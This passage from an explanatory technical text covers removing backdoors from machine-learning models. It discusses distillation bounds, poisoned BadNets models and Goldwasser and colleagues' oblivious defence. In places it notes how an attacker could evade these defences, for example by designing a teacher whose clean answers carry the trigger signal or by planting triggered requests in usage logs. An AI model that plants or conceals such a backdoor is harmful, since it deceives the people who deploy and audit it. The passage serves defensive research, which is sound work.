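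Their defence also requires the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. Otherwise, there would be no way to tell which of two almost identical functions was the original. The Nε argument doesn't need this requirement because its guarantee is weaker. The student is only as good as one distilled from the clean model, and an attacker can still look for inputs that such a student gets wrong.

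### When the premises fail

The argument applies only to a fresh student that learns from the teacher's outputs. It doesn't cover a student that matches the teacher's internal features, as in *MEDIC*, because two models can give identical outputs but have different activations.

A harder problem is whether the suspect model matches a clean model outside the trigger region. The signature backdoor does, because it leaves the original classifier in place and overrides it only when an input passes the check, but a model trained on poisoned data generally doesn't. In Xu and colleagues' *BadNets* comparison, the poisoned model's clean accuracy started 2.07 points below that of its never-poisoned counterpart, so the two must disagree on at least 2.07% of clean test images. At that rate, about 1,000 of 50,000 hard labels would differ, and almost all of the soft labels probably would too.

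Those differences may have nothing to do with the trigger. When the trigger is a plain patch, students rarely seem to learn the backdoor from them, but an attacker can design a teacher whose clean answers carry the signal. The Nε bound can't distinguish these cases. It is strongest for a backdoor like the signature one, which no benchmark could measure without the key. It gives almost no assurance about the poisoned models used in benchmarks, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

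The random-feature backdoor is a less certain case. The proof rules out any efficient test that reveals the backdoor in the original network without the key, and this includes distilling the network and then testing the student. But the attacker has the key, so the proof leaves open whether the trigger would still work on the student.

The other premise is that the transfer set is independent of the attacker. Web data may violate this premise, and so may usage logs, which can contain the attacker's own triggered requests. Even with independent data, ε isn't tiny if the trigger is made of common words or natural image features. The safest transfer set is private data that the attacker neither saw nor contributed to.

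Some contamination might be harmless if the hidden rule is hard enough to learn. Distillation on hard labels is learning from labelled examples, so Kaneko's reasoning applies, and an ordinary student can't learn a rule that no efficient learner could. The student might still memorise a few triggered inputs without learning to recognise new ones. Soft labels weaken this protection because an attacker could use the probabilities to pass on more information about the rule.

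### Removal with a proof

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They guarantee that the defence produces a model "essentially the same" as one drawn from a set of clean models that the defender defines without reference to the suspect. In the strongest version, the probability of any event differs by at most a negligible amount between the two. The Nε argument gives the same type of guarantee, but it allows a difference of up to Nε and uses the clean model's student for comparison.

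The suspect model must be accurate, which the defender can check with labelled samples. The other condition is that the task's correct answers must follow, at least approximately, one of a few simple kinds of function.

The strongest result produces a whole clean model for tasks in which every input is a random string of +1s and −1s. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries. A majority vote among three entries, for example, is:

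½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is small. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy, as are functions that depend on only a few entries. The defence queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then discards the model and estimates those weights again from correctly labelled examples. A backdoor that changes one answer in a million can shift each weight by at most 0.000002, so it can't change which products the defence finds.

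Goldwasser and colleagues' defence can clean one prediction at a time when the correct answer is a number and is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the input. In the linear case, the defence queries the suspect model at two random points on a line through the input and extrapolates. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't steer the queries towards the trigger. The drawback is that, in the basic version, the suspect model's answers must be about 20n times as precise as the cleaned prediction, where n is the number of input dimensions.

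These guarantees cover any sufficiently accurate suspect, even one whose clean answers carry a hidden signal, a case the Nε argument can't cover. But their conditions are strict. For the majority vote above, the proof requires the suspect to be wrong on no more than about 0.17% of inputs, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the *BadNets* comparison were wrong on 6% to 8%. Photographs and text also aren't uniformly random strings, and nobody knows a simple formula for their correct labels.

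No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct labels follow no pattern, the suspect model's output on one input carries no information about any other input, so the defender does no better by querying the suspect model than by collecting labelled examples and training a new model without it.
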